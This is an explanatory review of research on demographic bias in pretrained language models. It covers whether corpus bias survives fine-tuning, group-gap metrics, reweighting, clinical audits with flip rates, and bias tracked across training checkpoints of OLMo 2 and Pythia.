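# Bias that persists through fine-tuning of pretrained language models, and reweighting as a remedy

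## What pretraining, fine-tuning, corpus bias and reweighting mean

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words by training on a very large collection of text, called the corpus. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a specific job, such as filtering abusive comments, predicting a diagnosis from a nurse's notes or answering questions in a chat. The corpus also contains patterns that a model should not rely on, called corpus biases, such as a nationality that often appears near the word "lazy". Much research concerns whether corpus biases still affect a model after fine-tuning, and why fine-tuned models do badly on whatever was scarce in their data. Reweighting is a proposed remedy that makes some training examples count more than others without changing the examples themselves.

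Four teams in this research share the citation "Zhang et al.", and only first names tell them apart. *Hurtful Words* (Haoran Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) studies clinical text, the notes of intensive-care patients. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Sheng Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) uses cloze tests, which are sentences with a gap to fill. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Yian Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) presents learning curves, which plot a model's skill against the amount of its pretraining text. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Guanhua Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) is about instance weights, the numbers that make one training example count for more than another.

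### From predicting words to doing a job

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text supplies the answers. The training software hides a word, and the network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The software then calculates the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the hidden word. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

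BERT, the model behind much of the older evidence, learned in this way from 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network to predict a random 15% of the word pieces using the words on both sides, and to tell whether one sentence follows another. BERT is an encoder, which means it turns a text into lists of numbers that another program can use. GPT-type models predict the next word using only the words to its left, which is why they can write.

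This loss does not distinguish a rule of grammar from a stereotype. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he" in the corpus, a model that expects "she" has a lower loss. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore conjecture that models learn stereotyped associations the same way they learn the rest of the language.

What happens next depends on the form of adaptation, and so does the meaning of the phrase "the bias survives fine-tuning".

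In full fine-tuning, developers add a small new output layer that predicts labels and then train the whole network further on labelled examples. This takes much less computation than pretraining; reproducing any of Devlin and colleagues' results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google machine-learning processor. Because fine-tuning can change every weight, it could erase an association that the model learned from the corpus. It could also leave the association unchanged, or strengthen it, because the labelled examples have biases of their own. Finding out whether the association survives therefore takes an experiment. Testing only the finished classifier is not enough, because a gap in its decisions may come from the corpus or from the labelled data. To find out which, researchers have to change one of them and hold the other fixed.

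When the encoder is frozen, its pretrained weights stay unchanged and only a small classifier learns, using the encoder's output. Accuracy may drop only slightly, as when Devlin and colleagues came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The encoder keeps any bias it had, but whether the classifier uses that bias is an open question. Haoran Zhang and colleagues froze BERT for their 57 clinical prediction tasks because they wanted to judge its representations without altering them. Their results are therefore evidence about what a classifier can draw from an unchanged encoder, though their phrase "fine-tuning tasks" can easily lead readers to take them as evidence about full fine-tuning.

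After instruction tuning, a model still generates text. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took a model with 137 billion weights and 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each dataset that put its task into plain words ("Translate this sentence to French"), and trained the model further on the result. The model then did better on types of task left out of this training. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this kind of training as continued training with the pretraining loss on examples of the desired behaviour, which shapes how a model responds more than what it can do. For current chat models, it is one part of post-training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) term for refining the base model that pretraining produces. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good outputs that it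 generates.

An instruction-tuned model still assigns probabilities to sentences, so researchers can run the same test before and after instruction tuning. Yahia and colleagues use pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and count how often the model gives the stereotype the higher probability. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. Bias survives tuning, in this sense, if the score stays the same. Users read a chat model's replies, not its sentence probabilities, so a stable score does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

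### Associations, worse performance and spurious cues

The word "bias" covers at least three things in these studies.

One kind of bias is a demographic association, a link in the model between a group and a trait or outcome. Haoran Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on scientific papers, a line adapted from real hospital notes about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", with the place the patient was sent left blank. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as "white" or "caucasian" and "prison" when the patient was "black" or "african american".

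A model can also work less well for some people, with no stereotype involved. In their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) cite software that misclassified African-American English, such as "he woke af", as non-English more often than it did standard American equivalents. They list such "disparate system performance" separately from stereotyping. Sheng Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe models as "learning to speak more like some than like others".

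A spurious cue is a word or other feature that predicts the label in a dataset but not in general. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues examined a public collection of 159,686 comments, of which 9.6% were toxic. Among the 868 comments containing the word "gay", 57.4% were toxic. A classifier that treats the word itself as a sign of abuse will do well on such data, and models in their experiments marked "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive. "Gay" is an identity term, a word that names a demographic group, but spurious cues can also be unrelated to people. In datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the two sentences of a "yes" pair often share most of their words. A model that relies on this overlap will wrongly predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

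The categories overlap. In the comment data, the word "gay" is a spurious cue, carries a demographic association, and produces more false alarms on one set of comments. Still, the categories require different tests, and a model may pass one and fail another. Most tests with identity terms cover only comments that mention a group, not comments that its members write.

### What is rare, and in which data

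Studies of rare phenomena likewise mix several things, one of which is how rare a construction is in the language. Subject and verb must agree in nearly every English sentence, while questions like "Which book did the teacher say the student had read?", where "which book" is the object of the distant verb "read", are much less common. Yian Zhang and colleagues give two likely reasons why models need more text to master such questions: their rarity and the distance between the linked words.

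When a dataset includes few people from a group, the model has little to learn from and researchers have little data for measuring how well it performs on that group. Haoran Zhang and colleagues excluded patients who paid for themselves and those on one type of government insurance from their comparison of insurance groups because there were too few of them. Sheng Zhang and colleagues split 307 test-takers by age, gender, education and ethnicity into sixteen groups, five of which had four members or fewer. A performance figure for a group that small depends heavily on who happened to take the test.

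Finally, there may be few counterexamples, meaning training examples in which the spurious cue points to the wrong label, such as a harmless comment with the word "gay" or a pair of overlapping sentences where the answer is "no". In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) attribute pretrained models' resistance to such cues to a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Counterexamples can be rare even when a group is fairly common. In the toxic-comment collection, "gay" appears in 868 comments and "Mexican" in 116, yet the labels for "gay" are far more lopsided, with only about 370 of the 868 comments harmless.

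### Bias in the model and bias in its decisions

Intrinsic bias is bias measured in the language model itself. The sentence pairs about Italy test for it, as does comparing the probability the model gives "happy" after different group names. Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic, is bias in the model's decisions after it has been adapted to a task, such as a higher rate of false alarms on comments that mention one religion. The boundary is not quite settled. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) counts fill-in-the-blank tests as intrinsic, whereas the survey *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2024) counts them as extrinsic.

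Intrinsic tests need no task or labelled data, but their results often do not predict bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports this for older word vectors. Cao and colleagues compared both kinds of measure across 19 models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found few significant positive correlations, partly because the tests measured different things. When they rebuilt one intrinsic test around toxic words, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text across gender groups rose from 0.21 to 0.91, though most of the other correlations were still not significant. The form of adaptation may also matter. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites earlier work that found weak links between the two kinds of bias under fine-tuning and stronger ones when models are adapted by prompts alone.

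Recent chat models show the same split. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight of them to distribute 100 points of probability over levels of social status for Chilean surnames, which tests association by direct question rather than by sentence probabilities. Seven of the eight gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, with a difference of 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same models then scored applicants who had identical records but different surnames. An elite surname had a negligible effect in five models and gave no consistent advantage in the other three. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but they show that a model can strongly associate surnames with status and still score applicants even-handedly.

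### Measuring a gap between groups

Most measures of downstream bias start from a table of right and wrong decisions for each group. For example, a hypothetical filter for abusive comments might be tested on 200 comments, half containing identity term A and half containing identity term B.

| | Abusive, flagged (true positive, TP) | Abusive, missed (false negative, FN) | Harmless, flagged (false positive, FP) | Harmless, passed (true negative, TN) |
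|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term A | 18 | 2 | 8 | 72 |
| Term B | 10 | 10 | 16 | 64 |

Haoran Zhang and colleagues define three gaps, each a rate for one group minus the same rate for the other:

- The recall gap compares the share of true cases that the classifier finds, TP / (TP + FN). Here it is 18/20 − 10/20 = 0.40.
- The specificity gap compares the share of negatives that it rightly lets pass, TN / (TN + FP). Here it is 72/80 − 64/80 = 0.10.
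- The parity gap compares the share that it flags, rightly or wrongly, (TP + FP) / N, where N is the size of the group. Here it is 26/100 − 26/100 = 0.

The filter flags both sets of comments equally often but still performs much worse on those with term B. The most important gap depends on the use. For diagnosis, Haoran Zhang and colleagues prioritize recall because a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm. They distrust parity in medicine because equal rates of positive predictions may introduce bias elsewhere. With more than two groups, they report each group's largest difference from any other group.

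Studies of toxic comments often use two sums instead. The false positive equality difference (FPED) is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), and the rate over the whole test set. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum for the false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP). In the example, the overall false positive rate is 24/160 = 0.15, so FPED is |0.10 − 0.15| + |0.20 − 0.15| = 0.10. The overall false negative rate is 12/40 = 0.30, so FNED is |0.10 − 0.30| + |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.40. When two terms divide the test set between them, FPED always equals the size of the specificity gap and FNED the size of the recall gap. With fifty terms, each sum has fifty differences, so values from studies with different lists of terms are not comparable. Researchers usually compute both sums on template sentences that differ only in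 the identity term, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl".

A useless model can score a perfect zero on all these measures, as Guanhua Zhang and colleagues point out for FPED and FNED. A filter that flags nothing has no gap of any kind between A and B, yet on the invented test set it would be right 80% of the time, against 82% for the filter in the table. A gap therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it. Many studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. Here that is 74%, for term B.

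### Reweighting

Ordinary training adds up the loss over all examples, counting each once. Reweighting first multiplies each example's loss by a number called its instance weight. In the toxic-comment data, harmless comments with the word "gay" would get a high weight and abusive ones a low weight, so that the word is no longer correlated with the label in the weighted data. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues treat the biased dataset as a skewed sample from a fairer distribution, in which an identity term carries no information about abuse, and choose weights that undo the skew. The method requires a list of identity terms but no new comments or labels. It also avoids the odd sentences produced by swapping gender words in existing text, such as "He gives birth." However, if a dataset has only three harmless comments with some identity term, a large weight increases their influence but adds no variety.

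## Audits of group gaps in pretrained models and the classifiers built on them

An audit compares a finished model's predictions for different groups, or for copies of one text that differ only in a demographic word. Many audits concern medicine, where patient records usually include sex, ethnicity and insurance, and where a missed diagnosis can do obvious harm. Some audits examine a pretrained model directly, and others examine classifiers trained on top of it or fine-tuned from it. Only audits of fine-tuned models give direct evidence of whether corpus bias survives fine-tuning.

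### Hospital notes and gendered words

Haoran Zhang and colleagues took SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on the roughly 2 million notes in MIMIC-III, a database of patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. This let them compare the encoder before and after the extra training.

For the comparison they used the log-probability bias score, which Kurita and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It measures how much a medical term changes the probability of a gendered word. In Kurita and colleagues' definition, the calculation has four steps:

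1. Write a template sentence with one slot for a gendered word and one for a medical term, such as "[gender] with a history of [condition]".
2. Fill in the condition, hide the gendered word, and record the probability *p* that the model gives to a word such as "man" in that slot.
3. Hide the condition too, and record the probability of "man" again. This is the prior, *p*₀.
4. Calculate log(*p* / *p*₀).

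If the score did not divide by the prior probability, a model that gives "man" a high probability in every sentence would seem to link men with every disease. Suppose "man" has a probability of 0.20 when the condition is hidden and 0.30 when the sentence mentions hypertension. Its score is then ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the probability of "woman" falls from 0.20 to 0.16, its score is about −0.22.

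Haoran Zhang and colleagues calculated scores for eight medical topics, using between 256 and 18,000 template sentences for each. In the original SciBERT, scores for male and female words differed significantly on two topics, heart disease and mental illness, and were higher for female words on both. After training on the notes, they differed significantly on every topic except painkillers, and were higher for male words on all seven. The widest difference was for HIV, with 0.616 for male words and −1.247 for female words.

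The scores probably shifted towards male words because men were the majority of patients for almost every topic in the notes, including 64.6% for HIV. Some of what the encoder learned may therefore be accurate for this hospital. Hypertension is more worrying, because it is about equally common in men and women in the general population but appears more often in the men's discharge notes. The gender ratio does not explain every shift, however, since the scores for mental illness also moved towards male words even though women made up 51.6% of those patients.

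### Fifty-seven predictions from a frozen encoder

Haoran Zhang and colleagues then tested whether classifiers built on the new encoder performed equally well for different groups of patients. They set up 57 yes-or-no tasks. One was to predict death in hospital, 28 were to identify diagnoses from all of a patient's notes, and 28 were to identify the same diagnoses from the first note alone. For each task, a small neural network received the frozen encoder's output, the patient's age, and three standard scores of illness severity.

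The table gives the number of tasks with a statistically significant gap in recall, the share of true cases found. For ethnicity and insurance, each group is compared with whichever other group differed most from it. The last column corrects for the large number of tests.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap (of 57) | Of these, recall higher for the named group | Significant after correction |
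|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| English speakers | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| "Other" ethnicity | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Medicare | 33 | 28 | 35 |
| Medicaid | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| Private insurance | 15 | 1 | 12 |

The authors conclude that the gaps often favour the majority group, with language as an exception: in five of the seven tasks with a language gap, recall was higher for patients who did not speak English. The correction matters for both claims. With 57 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would come out significant even if no gap were real. Only one language gap survived the correction, and that one favoured English speakers. Of the six gender gaps that survived, only about a third favoured men. The results for Hispanic patients and for insurance are much sturdier.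 (The Medicare count rises from 33 to 35, which a stricter threshold alone cannot cause, so the corrected and uncorrected counts probably come from slightly different tests.)

The Medicare result, which looks like the clearest case of unequal performance, may not come from a stereotype in the encoder. Specificity differed significantly in 48 tasks, and Medicare patients had higher specificity in only 6% of them. The classifiers therefore flagged Medicare patients more readily, which caught more of the sick but also raised more false alarms. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, so a higher rate of illness could produce this pattern. Hispanic patients had lower recall and higher specificity wherever the gaps were significant, so the classifiers missed more of the illness among them, whatever the cause.

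Haoran Zhang and colleagues did not try to separate the possible causes of the gaps. A group may have had too few patients in the data. The labels may have been wrong, since they came from codes that the hospital's billing department assigned after each stay. There may also have been real clinical differences. The researchers suggest that women's illnesses more often occur in complex combinations, which makes any single one harder to predict. They also did not run the 57 tasks on the original SciBERT, so the gaps cannot be traced specifically to the hospital notes.

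The study's main limitation on the question of persistence is that its encoder was frozen. The study is evidence that corpus bias can reach classifiers, but not that the bias would persist through full fine-tuning.

### An attempt to remove gender from the encoder

The same team also tried to remove the bias during pretraining, with a method called adversarial debiasing. They attached small networks, called discriminators, that tried to predict the patient's gender from the encoder's summary of the text. Training adjusted the discriminators to predict gender better, and adjusted the encoder to make their task harder while it continued to learn word prediction. In effect, the encoder minimized

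*L*(language) − λ · *L*(gender),

where *L*(language) is the ordinary pretraining loss, *L*(gender) is the discriminators' loss, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. The team used λ = 1. The method needs no labels for the later medical tasks, so a successful version would have given them a debiased encoder to release for general use.

The method had little effect on the gaps. The number of tasks with a significant gender gap in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the numbers with parity and specificity gaps stayed at 25 and 20. The drop in recall gaps is weak evidence that the method works, because a gap close to the significance threshold can lose significance after a small change in the classifier. When the team applied the method to language instead of gender, the number of significant recall gaps rose from 1 to 5 after correction.

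The debiased encoder had also kept much of the information about gender. The team trained a new classifier to predict gender from the encoder's output and measured its AUROC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair with one member of each gender. The AUROC was 0.92 for the ordinary encoder and 0.87 for the debiased one, where 0.5 is chance. Haoran Zhang and colleagues suspect that the discriminators were too small for an encoder as large as BERT, which could encode gender in patterns that they failed to detect. Removing all information about gender is also a problematic goal, because it would lead to equal rates of positive predictions across genders, the parity standard that the team distrusts in medicine.

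### Whose words the models predict

Sheng Zhang and colleagues tested 17 pretrained models directly, without classifiers. They used an existing dataset in which 307 people had completed 3,085 English sentences with one word each, and checked whether the models would predict the same words. For "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", half of the people wrote "cry", while one model's top prediction was "run", followed by "bark". They mainly measured how often a model's top word was among a group's most frequent answers.

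Across the 17 models, from the BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2 families, the fit was worst for young non-white men. Older white people also fared poorly. The best model overall, RoBERTa-large, matched its best-fitting group 65.2% of the time and its worst-fitting group 58.4%. Larger models predicted people's words better, but the gap between the best- and worst-fitting groups did not always shrink. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2 model, it fell from 4.9 to 3.6 percentage points, and it also fell slightly in ELECTRA. In RoBERTa it rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points, and it also rose in BERT and ALBERT.

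Some of the gap would remain even if the model had no bias of its own. When Sheng Zhang and colleagues compared individuals' answers with the most common answer across everyone, average agreement ranged from 58% to 75% depending on the group, and less-educated young non-white men were among the outliers. A model that always predicted the most common answer would therefore fit some groups worse than others. Users in those groups would get worse predictions either way, but the cause would be different from a model having learned mostly from other people's writing. The sample is also small for non-white groups, with only 47 participants spread over eight of the sixteen groups.

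In a follow-up study, *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) recruited 240 people, 60 for each of English, Spanish, German and French, balanced by gender and native-speaker status. The participants filled gaps in parallel sentences from the European Parliament, so every language had the same content. All three multilingual models had their largest group differences in German, where XLM-R's top word matched the answers of female native speakers 24.0% of the time and those of female non-native speakers 13.1%. In Spanish, its match rates for the four groups ranged only from 13.3% to 15.3%. A model that seems fair in one language may therefore not be fair in another. These figures are also rough, since each group gave on average only one or two answers per sentence.

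Neither team fine-tuned a model, so their results describe the pretrained models that developers start from. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews by many kinds of people, for example, might have different gaps or none.

### Audits after fine-tuning

Do the gaps get smaller once a model has trained on labelled examples? Recent audits point in different directions.

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Flan-T5 models to find mentions of circumstances such as unemployment or lack of transport in the notes of cancer patients. To test for bias, they had GPT-4 insert demographic words into artificial sentences, changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower", for example. The fine-tuned model changed its answer in 14.3% of the sentence pairs, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT. When the task was to find only circumstances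 that could harm the patient, the figures were 9.9% and 18.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models are less biased.

The comparison is encouraging, but fine-tuning is only one of several differences between the two systems. They had different pretraining and very different sizes, and ChatGPT received only instructions. Guevara and colleagues did not report the same test on Flan-T5 before fine-tuning, which would have been the natural baseline. They also trained their best models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones (18 million for a model with 11 billion), so the result cannot show what happens when every weight can change.

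By contrast, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, found larger recall gaps between groups in fully fine-tuned models than in prompted ones. They trained five BERT-type encoders on 3,543 sentences from hospital records to detect wording that casts patients in a negative light, such as some uses of "noncompliant", and compared them with larger models that received only a prompt with at most 32 labelled examples. The best fine-tuned encoder had a higher F1 score than the best prompted model (0.931 against 0.901). But the fine-tuned encoders' recall gaps averaged 3.7 percentage points by sex, 7.7 by age and 4.6 by race, while the corresponding averages for the prompted models were at most 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 points.

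Again the models differ in more than their training method, and the fine-tuning data could have created the gaps. Annotators marked 72% of the sentences about patients aged 26 to 50 as stigmatizing, but only 55% of those about patients over 75. An encoder trained on thousands of such labels can learn to associate younger patients with stigma, while a prompted model is given too few labels to do so. The prompted models' tiny gaps also call for caution, because the whole dataset has only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients, and one more miss changes recall for that group by 1.4 points. Race gaps of about one point are smaller than chance alone would usually produce in groups of this size.

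A better comparison tests the same model before and after fine-tuning, alongside a model with no pretraining. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) made this comparison outside medicine in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, using records of 471 clients of a homelessness charity. The task was to predict the best housing each client would obtain, on a four-level scale. They measured how far recall for each race and gender differed from overall recall, averaged over the four levels.

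| Model | Accuracy | Average recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, prompted | 23% | 0.012 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70% | 0.071 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries of case notes | 69% | 0.021 |
| Random forest, no language model | 61% | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and the gap. The prompted model's small gap means little, because its accuracy of 23% is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels. The random forest in the last row, a collection of decision trees, learned only from the charity's table of client data. It had the same average gap as the fine-tuned language model, so a gap of this size can arise without any training on text. Lee and colleagues suggest that one cause is the imbalance in the data, which had about four men for every woman.

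But the test set had only about 70 people, and the gaps varied widely. When the team added a line to the prompt about each client's earlier housing, the most predictive feature, the fine-tuned model with summaries stayed at 69% accuracy, but its largest single gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. With so few people at each housing level, a few changed predictions can cause a jump that large. The improvement from adding summaries needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

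*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) reports a gap that different rates in the labels may also explain. In its 754 hospital notes, stigmatizing language appeared in 62% of those about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients and in 26% of the rest. A transformer-based detector's false positive rates differed by 15.8 percentage points between the two sets of notes. Choosing a separate decision threshold for each group cut the difference to 6.7 points with almost no change in accuracy. This method adjusts decisions after training and requires knowing each patient's group when the detector runs, whereas reweighting, which researchers have also tried on patient records, changes the training itself. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 151 notes, in which the whole improvement amounts to a few false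 alarms.

Differences between hospitals can be much larger than any of these gaps. In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four medical encoders on US notes to pick out mentions of problems, tests and treatments, then tested them on notes from a hospital network in Pakistan. GatorTron's F1 was 0.84 on the US notes and 0.58 on the Pakistani ones. Fine-tuning on Pakistani notes instead raised its F1 on those notes to 0.78, although the team had only 200 labelled notes for training and testing combined. The other three encoders also recovered most of what they had lost, so US-centred pretraining evidently did not permanently limit the models on this task. But after the Pakistani fine-tuning, GatorTron's F1 on US notes was only 0.42. These results compare places and styles of record-keeping, so a single hospital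 cannot use them to predict how its own patient groups will fare.

### When a changed answer means bias

Many recent audits follow the method of Guevara and colleagues, which changes a demographic word, leaves the rest of the text alone, and measures how often the answer changes. This frequency is called a flip rate. Because the two versions describe the same patient, real clinical differences cannot explain the result. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, a 2026 experiment with paired case descriptions, concludes that if the two diagnoses differ, the demographic change caused the difference. The authors acknowledge that the design cannot reveal why the model responded to the word. The response could come from pretraining, fine-tuning, or later training on human preferences.

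Even the first conclusion holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and many models do not. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent (a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient) ten times on each of 16 invented cases, changing nothing between runs. Its decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

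A little algebra shows how the floor affects a flip rate. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability *p* for one version of a case and *q* for the other. One run of each version will disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)².

The terms in square brackets add up the rates at which each version disagrees with itself, so half their sum is the average floor. The demographic word adds only the square of its effect. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the floor is 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%, so a ten-point difference in the chance of admission, which would matter to patients, raises the flip rate by only one point.

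The direction of the flips is much more informative. In this example, 30% of the pairs change from no admission to admission and 20% change the other way, and the difference is the ten-point effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a test that counts the two directions separately. This test can still miss a bias that raises the chance of admission for some cases and lowers it for others. Finding such a bias requires running each case repeatedly.

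In the social-determinants study, Guevara and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable output. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model running on a company's servers still gave inconsistent outputs at that setting, so some of ChatGPT's 21.5% flip rate may be instability. GPT-4 also sometimes rephrased a sentence while inserting the demographic words, and the new phrasing may change a classifier's output. The lower flip rate of the fine-tuned models is therefore good evidence that they were more stable but weaker evidence that they were less biased.

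Large audits can detect consistent effects that are very small. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays with and without a label for the patient's race or sex. All three models changed some recommendations when the label was added, and the pattern differed between models. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients and Asian patients a slightly better one. The largest effect on any graded recommendation was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent grades.

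The choice of measure can also decide whether a model passes an audit. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a graph-based model ranked patients by risk best in most groups of a hospital dataset, but did no better than chance for Asian patients. A small fine-tuned Llama model was less accurate for most groups, but when each model was judged on the racial group it served worst, the Llama model had the best result.

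*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) prompted five models to rate the urgency of 18,714 emergency cases based on real records. Changing the patient's gender shifted the ratings of one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a consistent direction, but its ratings matched actual hospital admissions almost equally well for men and women, with a gap of 0.013. These results are compatible because the first test compares each patient with an edited copy, while the second compares real men with real women. Checking the ratings only against admissions would have missed the effect of gender.

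## Bias tracked through the training stages of large language models

To see when a model acquired a bias, researchers need copies of it saved during training, called checkpoints, which few developers release. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Pythia and related open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Other teams have swapped training data or weights between models to find out which stage a bias comes from.

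### From the untrained network to the chat model

The OLMo 2 checkpoints cover every stage of training. Mid-training follows pretraining and is a much shorter period of word prediction on other data. Post-training then uses example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check.

Yahia and colleagues scored the checkpoints on two sets of sentence pairs, like the pair about lazy and diligent Italians. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 pairs covering ten types of bias, such as race, age and disability, and part of StereoSet, with 2,106 items on race, profession, gender and religion. The score on both sets is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability.

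The table follows the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights. The last column gives scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Guessing would score 50%.

| Point in training | CrowS-Pairs, all pairs | CrowS-Pairs, religion only | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 46.1% | 20.7% | 51.5% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 34.2% | 50.6% |
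| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pretraining) | 58.1% | 43.2% | 58.6% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 43.2% | 65.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 43.2% | 64.1% |
| After training on example answers | 59.1% | 41.4% | 62.7% |
| After training on answer pairs | 59.9% | 43.2% | 63.5% |
| Final chat model | 59.7% | 44.1% | 64.0% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired bias mainly in the first 130,000 steps, because the bias score rose most steeply then. Almost nine-tenths of the total rise during pretraining happened in that period, and almost two-thirds had happened by step 10,000, when the model still scored at chance on WinoGrande. The model thus learned stereotyped associations along with basic word prediction, before it could do the kind of reasoning WinoGrande tests. The larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia also acquired most of their bias early.

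After pretraining, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point because some larger changes cancelled out. Between the end of mid-training and the final chat model, the score fell from 60.0% to 56.3% on race and rose from 53.2% to 57.9% on nationality.

### Word pairs in the corpus

If models learn stereotypes from words that appear together, their preferences should match the counts in their own pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues tested this on samples of the OLMo 2 and Pythia corpora. For each sentence pair they calculated, in effect,

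Δ = log₂ [ *n*(Italy, lazy) / *n*(lazy) ] − log₂ [ *n*(Italy, diligent) / *n*(diligent) ],

where *n*(lazy) is the number of times "lazy" occurs and *n*(Italy, lazy) is the number of mentions of "Italy" with "lazy" within 40 words. (They defined Δ as a difference in pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. The frequency of "Italy" cancels out. They also added 1 to every count to avoid zeros.)

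Suppose "lazy" occurs 20,000 times and appears near 320 mentions of Italy, while "diligent" occurs 5,000 times and appears near 40. The ratios are 1.6% and 0.8%, so Δ is log₂(1.6/0.8), or 1. Relative to its own frequency, "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as "diligent".

The team then tested whether the model tended to favour the stereotype on pairs with a higher Δ. They first removed the effects of word frequency and sentence length, since a model gives common words a higher probability whatever the group. The untrained networks showed no correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. It then stayed fairly stable through post-training in OLMo 2.

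This is good evidence that the preferences reflect the corpus, and the early timing is consistent with that. But nobody altered the corpus, so the test does not prove that the nearby words caused the preferences. A count within 40 words also cannot distinguish a text that calls Italians lazy from one that criticizes the stereotype.

### Ten seeds and twenty-five data recipes

To see how much bias scores depend on chance, Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million weights each. The models were trained on the same text but with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. In all ten, the scores rose early and then levelled off. Final scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet.

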